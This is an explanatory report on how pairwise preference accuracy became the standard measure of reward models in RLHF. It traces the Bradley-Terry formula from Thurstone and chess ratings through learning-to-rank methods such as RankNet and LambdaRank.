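# How pairwise preference accuracy became the standard measure of reward models

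## What a reward model is and what pairwise accuracy measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. When developers train a chatbot, the reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers with higher scores. The reward model is usually a language model retrained on records of people or other AI systems choosing between two answers. Researchers usually test it on answer pairs kept out of its training. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Public leaderboards rank reward models by pairwise accuracy, but studies disagree on whether higher accuracy leads to a better chatbot.

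### The training pipeline

The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it at OpenAI to train models that summarize Reddit posts, and their three steps are still the standard outline of the method.

The first step is to collect preferences. For each post, Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several sources, including the language model in training and the original human author, and hired labelers to pick the better of two. They released 64,832 such comparisons. The method uses comparisons mainly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a typical example from the PRISM dataset. Someone asks who the South African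 president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the information may be out of date, and the person prefers the second answer. Some labelers also record how strongly they prefer an answer, but most developers discard this and keep only which answer the labeler chose, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

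To fit the reward model, developers next take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. For a language model with seven billion parameters, the new layer typically computes a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers that represent the prompt and answer. Training then adjusts the weights until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones.

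In the last step, developers use the scores to improve the answers of a language model, called the policy. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This requires generating N answers per prompt instead of one, but it doesn't train or change the policy.

Policy gradient methods change the policy in rounds. In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then estimates each answer's advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the policy's average score. It adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The common algorithms are PPO (proximal policy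 optimization), RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). They differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they keep each update small.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy. The policy then maximizes

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. KL divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and λ sets how much that movement costs. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model trained. The penalty is optional. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, set it to zero in all their PPO runs.

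When developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming, they can now often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. They still use reward models for helpfulness, tone and much of safety, which have no such checker.

### The training loss

The formula for fitting a reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write d for the gap between the two scores in a pair:

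d = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a person picks the chosen answer at σ(d), where σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That comes to the same thing as minimizing, on average over all pairs,

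loss = −log σ(d)

with the natural logarithm. For a statistician this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.0 on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good. Stiennon and colleagues had to choose a zero point by hand, and shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says that researchers have to evaluate reward models in other ways because the raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. It lists accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration (whether the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer) and downstream behavior.

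The same loss can also train a policy with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from the penalized objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form: it multiplies the starting policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Liu and colleagues show what follows from turning this around. The score of an answer must equal

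λ × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

and the prompt term cancels as soon as one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. So DPO puts these log ratios into −log σ(d) and adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs. A DPO policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, and researchers can measure its pairwise accuracy like any other.

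### Pairwise accuracy

For n labelled pairs with score gaps d₁ to dₙ,

pairwise accuracy = (number of pairs with d > 0) / n

With two answers to compare, random scores get 50%. In most of Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* (2025), the test is to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing gets 25%. The practical ceiling may be well under 100%, because people disagree about which answer is better. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the RewardBench leaderboard, puts the ceiling on older test sets at 60 to 70%, so a reward model that gets 68% on such data may have little left to gain.

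Loss and accuracy are both functions of d, but accuracy keeps only its sign. Take one pair and three reward models:

| Reward model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap d | Predicted probability | Loss | Accuracy on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 100% |
| B | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 100% |
| C | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0% |

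Models A and B have the same accuracy, although B is practically guessing. Its loss of 0.69 is what a reward model would get by giving both answers the same score. Models B and C are nearly identical, but their accuracies are at opposite ends of the scale. Over thousands of pairs, jumps like the one between B and C largely average out. The difference between A and B may not, because a reward model can put every pair in the right order by a tiny margin.

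How much that matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N uses only their order, so A and B pick the same answer from this pair. A policy gradient also depends on the size of the gap. If the policy writes these two answers equally often, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 under model A but +0.005 and −0.005 under model B, so the gradient from this pair is a hundred times smaller under B. Many developers rescale scores before training, which would make the two models equivalent if B's gaps were a hundredth of A's on every pair. But a single scaling factor can't fix uneven spacing. A reward model can have perfect accuracy and still give the policy very little to learn from if it puts wide gaps between terrible answers and decent ones, but almost none between the decent answers that the policy actually writes.

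Even for best-of-N, pairwise accuracy is a lenient test, because the preferred answer has to beat all of its rivals at once. If a reward model gets 90% of pairs right and its mistakes are independent, the preferred answer beats three rivals only about 73% of the time. For this reason, *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow differing preferences, reports both pairwise accuracy and how often the preferred answer beats all of its rivals.

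Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test, and the score doesn't show what they were. A pair that sets a correct answer against gibberish counts as much as one that sets a correct proof against a proof with one subtle error. Small reward models reached 100% on some parts of RewardBench, while the best ones reached about 75% on others. The test pairs may also differ from what the reward model will score in use. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during policy gradient training the reward model scores only the training prompts and the policy's current answers. Benchmark pairs usually come from other prompts and other language models, and if those differ enough from the training material, the measured accuracy can mislead.

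The formula for accuracy doesn't include the policy, which is the language model a developer means to train with the reward model. A reward model therefore gets the same score for every policy. But different policies write different answers to the same prompt, and a reward model may tell one policy's likely answers apart well and another's hardly at all. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model for RLHF varied with the training setup, and that results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

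### Why the measure is convenient

There is still a sensible argument for accuracy. If a reward model ranks most pairs correctly, training a policy to score higher should mostly improve its answers. Razin and colleagues call accuracy "a natural yardstick" for this reason, though they go on to criticize it.

Pairwise accuracy is also cheaper to measure than the results of RLHF. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, describe the ultimate test of a reward model as whether it leads to a good language model after RLHF. To run that test, a developer has to train a new language model for each candidate reward model and then evaluate the result, ideally with human judges, which Frick and colleagues call prohibitively expensive and slow. Wen and colleagues note that when the trained policy turns out badly, the fault may lie in the reward model or in the optimization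 that came after it, and the test doesn't show which.

Pairwise accuracy avoids all of this. The reward model scores two answers per pair, and nobody has to train a policy. The measure also doesn't require the true reward, the exact worth of each answer to people, which nobody has access to. It requires only a record of which answer somebody preferred, and developers already have such records because they collected them to train the reward model. This let Lambert and colleagues compare more than 80 models in a single paper.

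Lambert suggests a held-out test of 50 to 200 examples that developers can run while they adjust training settings. A test this small can reveal a broken reward model but is not enough to choose between two good ones, because at a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 50 pairs and about 3 with 200.

The convention still holds in late 2026. *RightDiff* (2026), a November paper on a new kind of reward model, reports percentage accuracy on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench, and treats policy training as a separate research question. Liu and colleagues write that held-out accuracy does not by itself guarantee good downstream results, because optimization leads the policy toward answers unlike those in the test, including ones that the reward model overrates.

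In any other logistic regression, the share of held-out cases that the model classifies correctly is a check on fit, showing how well the model predicts more data of the same kind. A reward model, however, is used to train another model on answers that nobody has labelled. This report traces how a check on fit came to be treated as a measure of usefulness in training.

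## Paired comparisons from Thurstone to Bradley and Terry, 1927 to 1969

Researchers first used paired comparisons to measure things that have no standard unit, such as the quality of a handwriting sample or the taste of a pork roast. The formula that developers now use to fit reward models comes from that work, as do several assumptions that hold much better for comparing pork roasts than for comparing chatbot answers.

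### The problems behind the formula

The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone wrote *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) to place handwriting samples, children's drawings and opinions on a numerical scale. People can usually say which of two samples is better, but they don't always give the same answer when they see the pair again. Thurstone used this inconsistency as his unit of measurement. Two samples are close on the scale if an observer's picks split almost evenly, and farther apart the more often the observer picks the same one.

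In Thurstone's model, the quality that an observer perceives in a sample varies from one look to the next, following a normal distribution. The observer picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. The simplest version assumes that every sample varies by the same amount and that the variations are independent. The distance between two samples is then

S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

where x₁₂ is the normal deviate, or z-score, for the proportion of judgments that favor sample 1. If the observer prefers sample 1 in 75% of judgments, x₁₂ is 0.67 and the samples are 0.95 units apart, one unit being the standard deviation of a single sample's perceived quality.

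The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied how to rank chess players in a paper that later writers date to 1928 or 1929. Tournament organizers by then had every player meet every other the same number of times and ranked them by games won, as Zermelo (2001) explains at the start of the paper's English translation, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*. But if the schedule is uneven, a player can collect wins by meeting weak opponents. Zermelo gave each player a positive strength u, set the probability that player r beats player s at u_r / (u_r + u_s), and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood. He also proved that with an even schedule the estimated strengths rank the players exactly as their wins do, so the model is needed for ranking only when the schedule is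 uneven.

Few people noticed the paper. In *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on it, Glickman found no citation of the paper in the paired comparison literature before 1955. In *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, David and Edwards (2001) credit the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser with bringing it to statisticians' attention in the mid-1960s.

By then Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had independently reached the same formula, in 1952, for taste tests. Tasters tire, and they judge more easily with only a few samples in front of them, so an experimenter can give each taster a small part of the full set. Statisticians call this part an incomplete block, and the smallest useful block is a pair. In *Paired Comparisons*, a review of the method, Bradley (1982) recommends it for experiments in which "no natural measuring scale is available".

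In *Individual choice behavior*, first published in 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce asked the more general question of how people choose from a set of any size. His choice axiom requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. If someone picks coffee over tea three times out of four, coffee must remain three times as probable as tea when juice is added to the menu. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, show that the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive strength and people choose it with probability proportional to that strength. With two options, this rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

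Arpad Elo needed a method simple enough to rate a large population of chess players whose abilities changed over time. The United States Chess Federation adopted his system in the early 1960s, and the World Chess Federation followed in the early 1970s. On the modern scale, a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1. After a game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results.

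### Deriving the probability

Give each item a positive strength π, and suppose that people choose between two items in proportion to their strengths:

P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Now divide the top and bottom by π_A and write r for the natural logarithm of π:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + π_B / π_A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

This is the formula behind the reward model loss, and a reward model's score is the logarithm of a Bradley-Terry strength. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every strength by e^c, which cancels from the top and bottom of the first fraction, so the fraction stays the same. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes a passage in which Bradley and Terry recommended working with the logarithms because they lie on a linear scale.

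The odds of A over B are π_A / π_B, so odds multiply along a chain. Suppose people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1. The strengths must then be in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, and the odds of A over C must be 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7 or about 85.7%. If people instead prefer A to C by 3 to 1, no set of strengths can match all three results. Thurstone's simplest version predicts 86.5% for A over C, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results in practice.

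The argument also works in reverse. The statistician I. J. Good started in 1955 from the requirement that odds multiply, and Hamilton and colleagues show that this leads only to the Bradley-Terry formula. They also describe Thomas Jech's later argument for the requirement itself. Suppose A and C never meet, and we count A as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, count C as the winner if both results go the other way, and otherwise reserve judgment. In the example, A wins with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 and C with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, so the odds are again 6 to 1. Jech called this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues think that "seems a little bold", and they are right, because real preferences need not behave this way.

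### What the model assumes

To use the formula as these researchers did, one has to accept five things:

1. Each item has one strength on one scale, whatever it is up against.
2. Preferences are transitive. If people usually choose A over B and B over C, they must usually choose A over C, by at least as wide a margin as in either of the other pairs.
3. Judgments are independent, so one choice doesn't affect the next.
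4. All the judges come from one population with the same underlying preferences.
5. The judges compare the same few items many times. The formula itself doesn't require this, but estimating a separate strength for each item does.

Later statisticians relaxed some of these assumptions. Bradley's review covers versions that add a term for ties, which the basic model rules out, and others that add one for the advantage an item may get from being presented first.

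The fourth assumption worried people from the beginning. Thurstone thought it safe to pool judges as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Bradley and Terry's own data include two judges who disagreed about roasts from pigs on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 once in ten comparisons and diets 2 and 3 seven times each. The second chose the three diets seven, five and three times. In the pooled data the diets look about equally good, with a test statistic of 1.07, compared with about 2 expected by chance. A separate test for disagreement between the judges also has an expected value of about 2, but gives about 8.5. Chance would produce a value that high less than 2% of the time. The pooled scores therefore describe neither judge, and the same can happen when users disagree about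 what makes a good chatbot answer.

RLHF departs furthest from the fifth assumption. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* describes Thurstone's ideal as one observer judging every pair several hundred times. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, still works roughly like this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a count of more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, or over 26,000 per model. But in a typical RLHF preference dataset, each answer appears in only one pair. That gives N/2 comparisons for N answers, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

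A reward model avoids this by computing scores from features instead of estimating each score separately. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to a 1973 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, in which an item's score is a weighted sum of its measured features. A sports analyst could use it to rate a new team from its roster before the team has played. A reward model does the same with features that a language model extracts from the prompt and answer, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. This assumes, as taste testers didn't have to, that the features capture whatever makes people prefer one answer to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends interpreting the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

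### What these researchers checked

Thurstone wanted to compare the proportions the model predicted with those observers produced. If the normal distribution was the right choice, the differences should be smaller than under any other distribution, and Thurstone suggested trying rectangular and triangular ones. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later described such checks of internal consistency as one of the law's attractions, given that its unit of measurement was "frankly subjective".

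Bradley ran formal tests, and one of the review's examples shows how they work. Otto Dykstra had published 372 comparisons among four variations of a food product. The estimated strengths, which sum to one, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Nobody compared variations 3 and 4, but the model still gives a probability of 62% that a taster would prefer 3. For the other pairs, one can set the model's expected counts beside the real ones:

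| Pair | Comparisons | Times tasters chose the first | Model's expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 140 | 112 | 115.9 |
| 3 over 1 | 54 | 39 | 36.7 |
| 4 over 1 | 57 | 34 | 32.5 |
| 2 over 3 | 63 | 46 | 43.7 |
| 2 over 4 | 58 | 47 | 45.5 |

Bradley first used these data to test whether tasters like all four variations equally. The test statistic is 103, where chance would give about 3, so they clearly do not. He then tested whether one strength per variation describes the data as well as a separate probability for each pair. This statistic is 2.02, where chance would give about 2, so there is no sign of misfit. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it didn't, one of the products often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

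Nobody in this work scored a model by the share of individual comparisons it predicted correctly. Thurstone and Bradley compared proportions, and Glickman's account of Zermelo describes only the estimation of strengths, with the New York tournament of 1924 as the example. The evidence is thinner for Luce and Elo. Elo's system forecast games, but it adjusts a rating according to how far the result differed from the expected score, so the size of the forecast matters as well as its direction.

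The model's pairwise accuracy on Dykstra's data would have been 75%. It ranks the variations 2, 3, 4, 1, and tasters chose the higher-ranked one in 278 of the 372 comparisons. No set of scores could do better, because this order agrees with the majority in every pair. Any other scores in the same order would also get 75%, even scores that put the odds of 2 over 1 at 1,000 to 1. Tasters favored 2 by 4 to 1, so Bradley's test of fit would reject those scores.

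That test depends on repeated comparisons. When each pair has only one judgment, the observed proportion is always 0 or 1, and a model with a separate probability for each pair fits any data perfectly. Researchers can still group pairs by predicted probability and check calibration, or count correct predictions on new pairs. Counting is simpler, and it suits a model meant to score items that nobody has compared. This may partly explain why accuracy became the standard, although nothing in the early literature shows anyone making that choice.

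### Tversky's intransitive choices

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky challenged the second assumption. Any model that gives each option a single value implies transitive preferences, however it computes the value. Tversky looked for conditions in which people would reliably violate transitivity.

The first experiment used five gambles, labeled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed prizes as numbers but chances only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences when comparing neighboring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to take the better chance when comparing a with e. They would then prefer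 a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a screening session, and the eight whose choices leaned toward intransitivity came back for five weekly sessions. Each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, knowing that they would play one of their chosen gambles for money. Six of the eight showed intransitive preferences, and for five of them a statistical test rejected transitivity at the 5% level. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. If odds multiply, the odds of choosing a over e should have been about 385 to 1, but the participant chose a over e only 15% of the time.

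A second experiment asked students to choose between fictional college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Among the 15 who passed a similar screening, 30.7% of triples were intransitive, compared with 19.9% expected under transitivity. None of them had realized their preferences were intransitive, and a few asked to see the experimenter's record.

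As Tversky said, he picked both the gambles and the participants to produce intransitivity, so these results don't show how common it is. In another group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the steps in probability were twice as large.

Psychologists have also disputed whether the participants were intransitive at all. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, report that the finding stayed controversial because of Tversky's statistical analysis. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking. *Risky decision making* describes an alternative explanation, that people switch between several transitive orders.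 Someone who ranks three options A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B the rest is transitive at every moment. Over many trials, however, they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times out of three. Whether people are intransitive or switch between orders, a single score per option can't reproduce that pattern, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

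## Pairwise error in learning to rank, 1998 to 2010

Thurstone and Bradley scored items that people had already compared, but nobody has compared most of the pages a search engine has to order. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began to treat ranking as a prediction problem. They trained a program on pairs in which one item should rank above the other, then used it to order new items. Researchers in this field, called learning to rank, were counting misordered pairs about twenty years before there were reward models for chatbots, and they learned early on in which cases that count is misleading.

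### Learning an order from pairs

*Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 1999) gives the example of a program that sorts email. If someone opens the third message in the list first, this suggests that it belonged above the others, though it doesn't prove that the message is urgent.

Their method has two stages. The first learns a preference function, which takes two items and returns a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers more strongly favoring the first item. The function is a weighted average of the outputs of several "ranking experts", such as search engines, and training lowers the weight of experts whose rankings conflict with the user's feedback. The loss is the probability that the function's ordering of a randomly chosen pair differs from that feedback, which is one minus pairwise accuracy.

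The second stage turns these preferences into a list. The preferences may contain cycles, in which case no list can satisfy all of them. Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the list that agrees most with the preferences is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They instead used a simple method that guarantees at least half the best possible agreement.

If the program gives each item a score instead, the second stage is just sorting. Freund, Iyer and colleagues first presented RankBoost at a conference in 1998 and described it more fully in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (2003). It learns a score for each item by adding up many crude rankings. One crude ranking might only separate the films that a certain viewer preferred to a given film from the rest. In each round the algorithm adds another, giving more weight to the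 pairs that the current total misorders. It aims to minimize the weighted share of misordered pairs. The score also has to work on films that the user hasn't rated, since those are the ones worth recommending. Like any single score per item, this score can't represent the cycles that Tversky studied.

### Clicks as comparisons

Search users rarely rate results, but they click on them. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, argued that a click is weak evidence of how good a page is in absolute terms, because users typically look at only the first ten or so links and click on the most promising. It is better evidence that the user preferred that link to the ones they skipped above it. If someone clicks on links 1, 3 and 7, they probably saw link 2 and passed over it, so link 3 should rank above link 2. By the same reasoning, link 7 should rank above links 2,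 4, 5 and 6.

Joachims fitted these preferences with a ranking support vector machine. A page's score is a weighted sum of features, such as its position in other search engines and how well its title matches the query. Training looks for weights w that satisfy, for each pair,

w · (features of preferred page − features of other page) ≥ 1 − ξ

where ξ is an allowance for error that training tries to keep small. Written this way, each pair is a single case for an ordinary classifier, which either gets it right or gets it wrong. Once comparison looks like classification, the share of correct cases is an obvious thing to report.

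Joachims reported that, with 112 queries from his own searches, pairwise error on held-out preferences fell to about 10%, well below the error of Google's or MSNSearch's rankings on the same preferences. The training data also included 50 comparisons with randomly chosen pages for every clicked link. If the test data did too, many of the test pairs were probably easy.

Joachims recognized that predicting preferences well might not make a search engine better, so he tested the learned ranking with about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund, who used it for their normal searches. The search engine mixed the learned ranking's results evenly with a rival's, without showing which was which, and recorded the clicks. Against Google, users clicked on more of the learned ranking's links for 29 queries and more of Google's for 13, with the other 46 tied or without clicks. The learned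 ranking also beat MSNSearch, 18 queries to 4. The trial was small and its users were a specialized group, but a reward model's accuracy also needs this kind of check.

### RankNet and the reward model loss

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. Their system, RankNet, came out of Microsoft. It gives each page a score s for a given query. For two pages with a score gap of d = s₁ − s₂, it sets the probability P that page 1 should rank higher at σ(d), where σ is again the logistic function. Training compares P with a target probability T, using the cross-entropy loss

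C = −T log P − (1 − T) log(1 − P)

When page 1 definitely should rank higher, T is 1, the second term disappears, and

C = −log P = −log σ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d))

Developers now fit reward models with the same loss that RankNet used. But in its search experiments RankNet took 569 ready-made features as input, many of them counts, whereas reward models learn their features from text. Its pairs came from relevance ratings that people had given to individual pages, not from direct choices between pages. Because the ratings were on a single scale, the pairs for a query couldn't form cycles, although direct choices can.

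RankNet's loss can also handle ties if T is set to 0.5. Training on ties made almost no difference in a test on artificial data, where RankNet ordered 69.0% of pairs correctly without it and 68.8% with it.

Burges and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper only to reject its assumption of underlying strengths as "overly restrictive for our needs". In the Bradley-Terry model, if A is certain to beat B and B is certain to beat C, B's strength must be zero for the first to hold and above zero for the second. The objection is correct but makes little practical difference, because RankNet's own probability reaches 1 only when the gap between scores is infinite. For any finite scores, the two models give the same probabilities. Burges and colleagues credit the logistic function to a 1988 paper on neural networks.

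"Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent" (2005), which introduced RankNet, reported pairwise accuracy only on artificial data. RankNet ordered up to 97.7% of test pairs correctly when a small random neural network had generated the true ranking, and 69.3% when a random polynomial had. For real data, from 17,004 queries to a commercial search engine, the paper used normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most weight to the top of the list. RankNet scored 0.488 out of 1, compared with 0.460 for the best of the older methods. NDCG on validation queries also determined which version of the network was kept.

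### Kendall's tau and the ROC curve

The share of correctly ordered pairs is closely related to two older statistics. Joachims gives a small example with five pages, whose correct order is d1, d2, d3, d4, d5. A program ranks them like this:

| Position | Page | Pages below it that belong above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d3 | d1, d2 |
| 2 | d2 | d1 |
| 3 | d1 | none |
| 4 | d4 | none |
| 5 | d5 | none |

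Three of the ten pairs are in the wrong order, so pairwise accuracy is 70%. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how far two rankings agree, is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of misordered ones, divided by the total:

tau = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4

Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two measures contain the same information. A random order has an average tau of 0, and a perfect order has a tau of 1.

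The other statistic, the area under the ROC curve, applies when each page is either relevant or irrelevant. If only d1 and d2 are relevant, six pairs contain one relevant and one irrelevant page. The program gets four of them right, because it wrongly ranks d3 above both relevant pages. The ROC curve follows the program's list from the top, moving up by 1/2 for each relevant page and right by 1/3 for each irrelevant one, so here it goes right, up, up, right, right. The first step to the right has no area beneath it and the other two have 1/3 each, so the total area is 2/3, the same as 4/6. Burges, Ragno and Le (2006) note in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* that the area always equals the fraction of pairs ordered correctly for this kind of label.

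All these measures penalize every misordered pair equally, wherever it is in the list. Joachims points out that when pages are judged either relevant or irrelevant, raising tau is the same as lowering the average rank of the relevant ones. Moving a relevant page from rank 15 to rank 10 therefore earns as much credit as moving it from rank 6 to rank 1, although very few search users would notice the first change.

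### When fewer errors make a worse list

Early experiments showed signs of this problem. Cohen and colleagues tested their system on 210 searches for the home pages of machine learning researchers, with one correct page per search. The number of misordered pairs in each search is therefore the correct page's rank minus one, so average rank measures pairwise error. The learned system's average rank was 4.9, while one of the individual search strategies averaged 6.7. Yet that strategy put the correct page first in 119 searches, compared with 114 for the learned system. The difference of five searches may be due to chance, but the learned system was no better at putting the correct page first, despite its clearly lower pairwise error.

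Freund and colleagues found a larger mismatch in film recommendations. They reasoned that people want to know what to watch, "not what movies to avoid at all costs". So besides measuring the share of misordered pairs, they scored each method's list as 1 divided by the rank of the first film that the user had given their highest rating. RankBoost did best on both measures once it had enough data. A nearest-neighbor method, which copied the tastes of the most similar viewer, did well on pairs but scored below random guessing, which averaged 0.45, on the first good film. The similar viewer hadn't seen some of the films, and the default score sometimes put those at the top. A regression method had the opposite pattern, doing barely better than chance on pairs but beating chance on the first good film.

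Search researchers therefore preferred measures that discount results further down the list. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives the formula for NDCG. If the page at rank i has relevance label l, then

DCG = sum over ranks of (2^l − 1) / log(1 + i)

and NDCG is DCG divided by the highest DCG possible for that query. The sum usually stops at a chosen rank, such as 10. With base-2 logarithms, a page with label 1 contributes 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.29 at rank 10. Moving it from rank 6 to rank 1 now earns about 16 times as much as moving it from rank 15 to rank 10.

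Burges illustrates the conflict with a list that has 13 pairwise errors. Moving the relevant page at the top down three places and the lowest relevant page up five reduces the errors to 11. The arithmetic is right, since the first move adds three errors and the second removes five. If the list contains just two relevant pages, they must start at ranks 1 and 15 and end at ranks 4 and 10. For a list of 15 pages, the measures then change as follows, with NDCG summed over the whole list:

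| Measure | Relevant pages at 1 and 15 | Relevant pages at 4 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Misordered pairs | 13 | 11 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 58% |
| NDCG | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Expected reciprocal rank | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Average precision | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Expected reciprocal rank models a user who reads down the list until a page satisfies them. Average precision calculates the share of results so far that are relevant at each relevant page, then averages those shares. Pairwise accuracy improves, but the other three measures get much worse because the user now has to read past three useless results before reaching a useful one.

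Joachims had partly justified counting misordered pairs by proving that their number sets a lower bound on average precision. In this example, having fewer misordered pairs raises the bound from 0.18 to 0.21, as the proof implies, but average precision itself falls from 0.57 to 0.23. It can fall while the bound rises because a ranking's average precision can start well above the bound.

The 2006 paper by Burges and colleagues gives a more extreme example. Two relevant documents start at the top and bottom of a list and move to ranks 2 and 3. With 1,000 documents, the number of misordered pairs drops from 998 to 2 and pairwise accuracy rises from 50% to 99.9%, but the first result is now irrelevant. The new list is worse for someone who reads only the first result, as it would be for a developer using best-of-N, but better for someone who reads three results. NDCG over the full list also improves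 slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69.

### Changing the gradients

Gradient descent can't train a model on NDCG directly, because the gradient of NDCG with respect to the pages' scores is either zero or undefined. A tiny change in a page's score usually leaves the order unchanged, so NDCG stays the same until two pages swap places, and then it jumps.

Burges, Ragno and Le got around this with LambdaRank. They realized that training needs only the gradients, and that a researcher can write those down without first writing a loss. LambdaRank sorts the pages by their current scores, takes each pair in which one page is more relevant, and pushes the two apart with a force of

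λ = 1 / (1 + e^d) × |ΔNDCG|

where d is the more relevant page's score minus the other's. The first factor is RankNet's gradient, which is large when the pair is in the wrong order. The second is how much NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places.

When all the scores are nearly equal in the list with relevant pages at ranks 1 and 15, RankNet pushes both relevant pages up equally, since each is compared with 13 irrelevant pages. LambdaRank pushes the page at rank 1 about six times as hard as the one at rank 15. When the scores are further apart, RankNet pushes the lower page harder because that page scores below the irrelevant pages, and LambdaRank's extra factor counteracts this difference.

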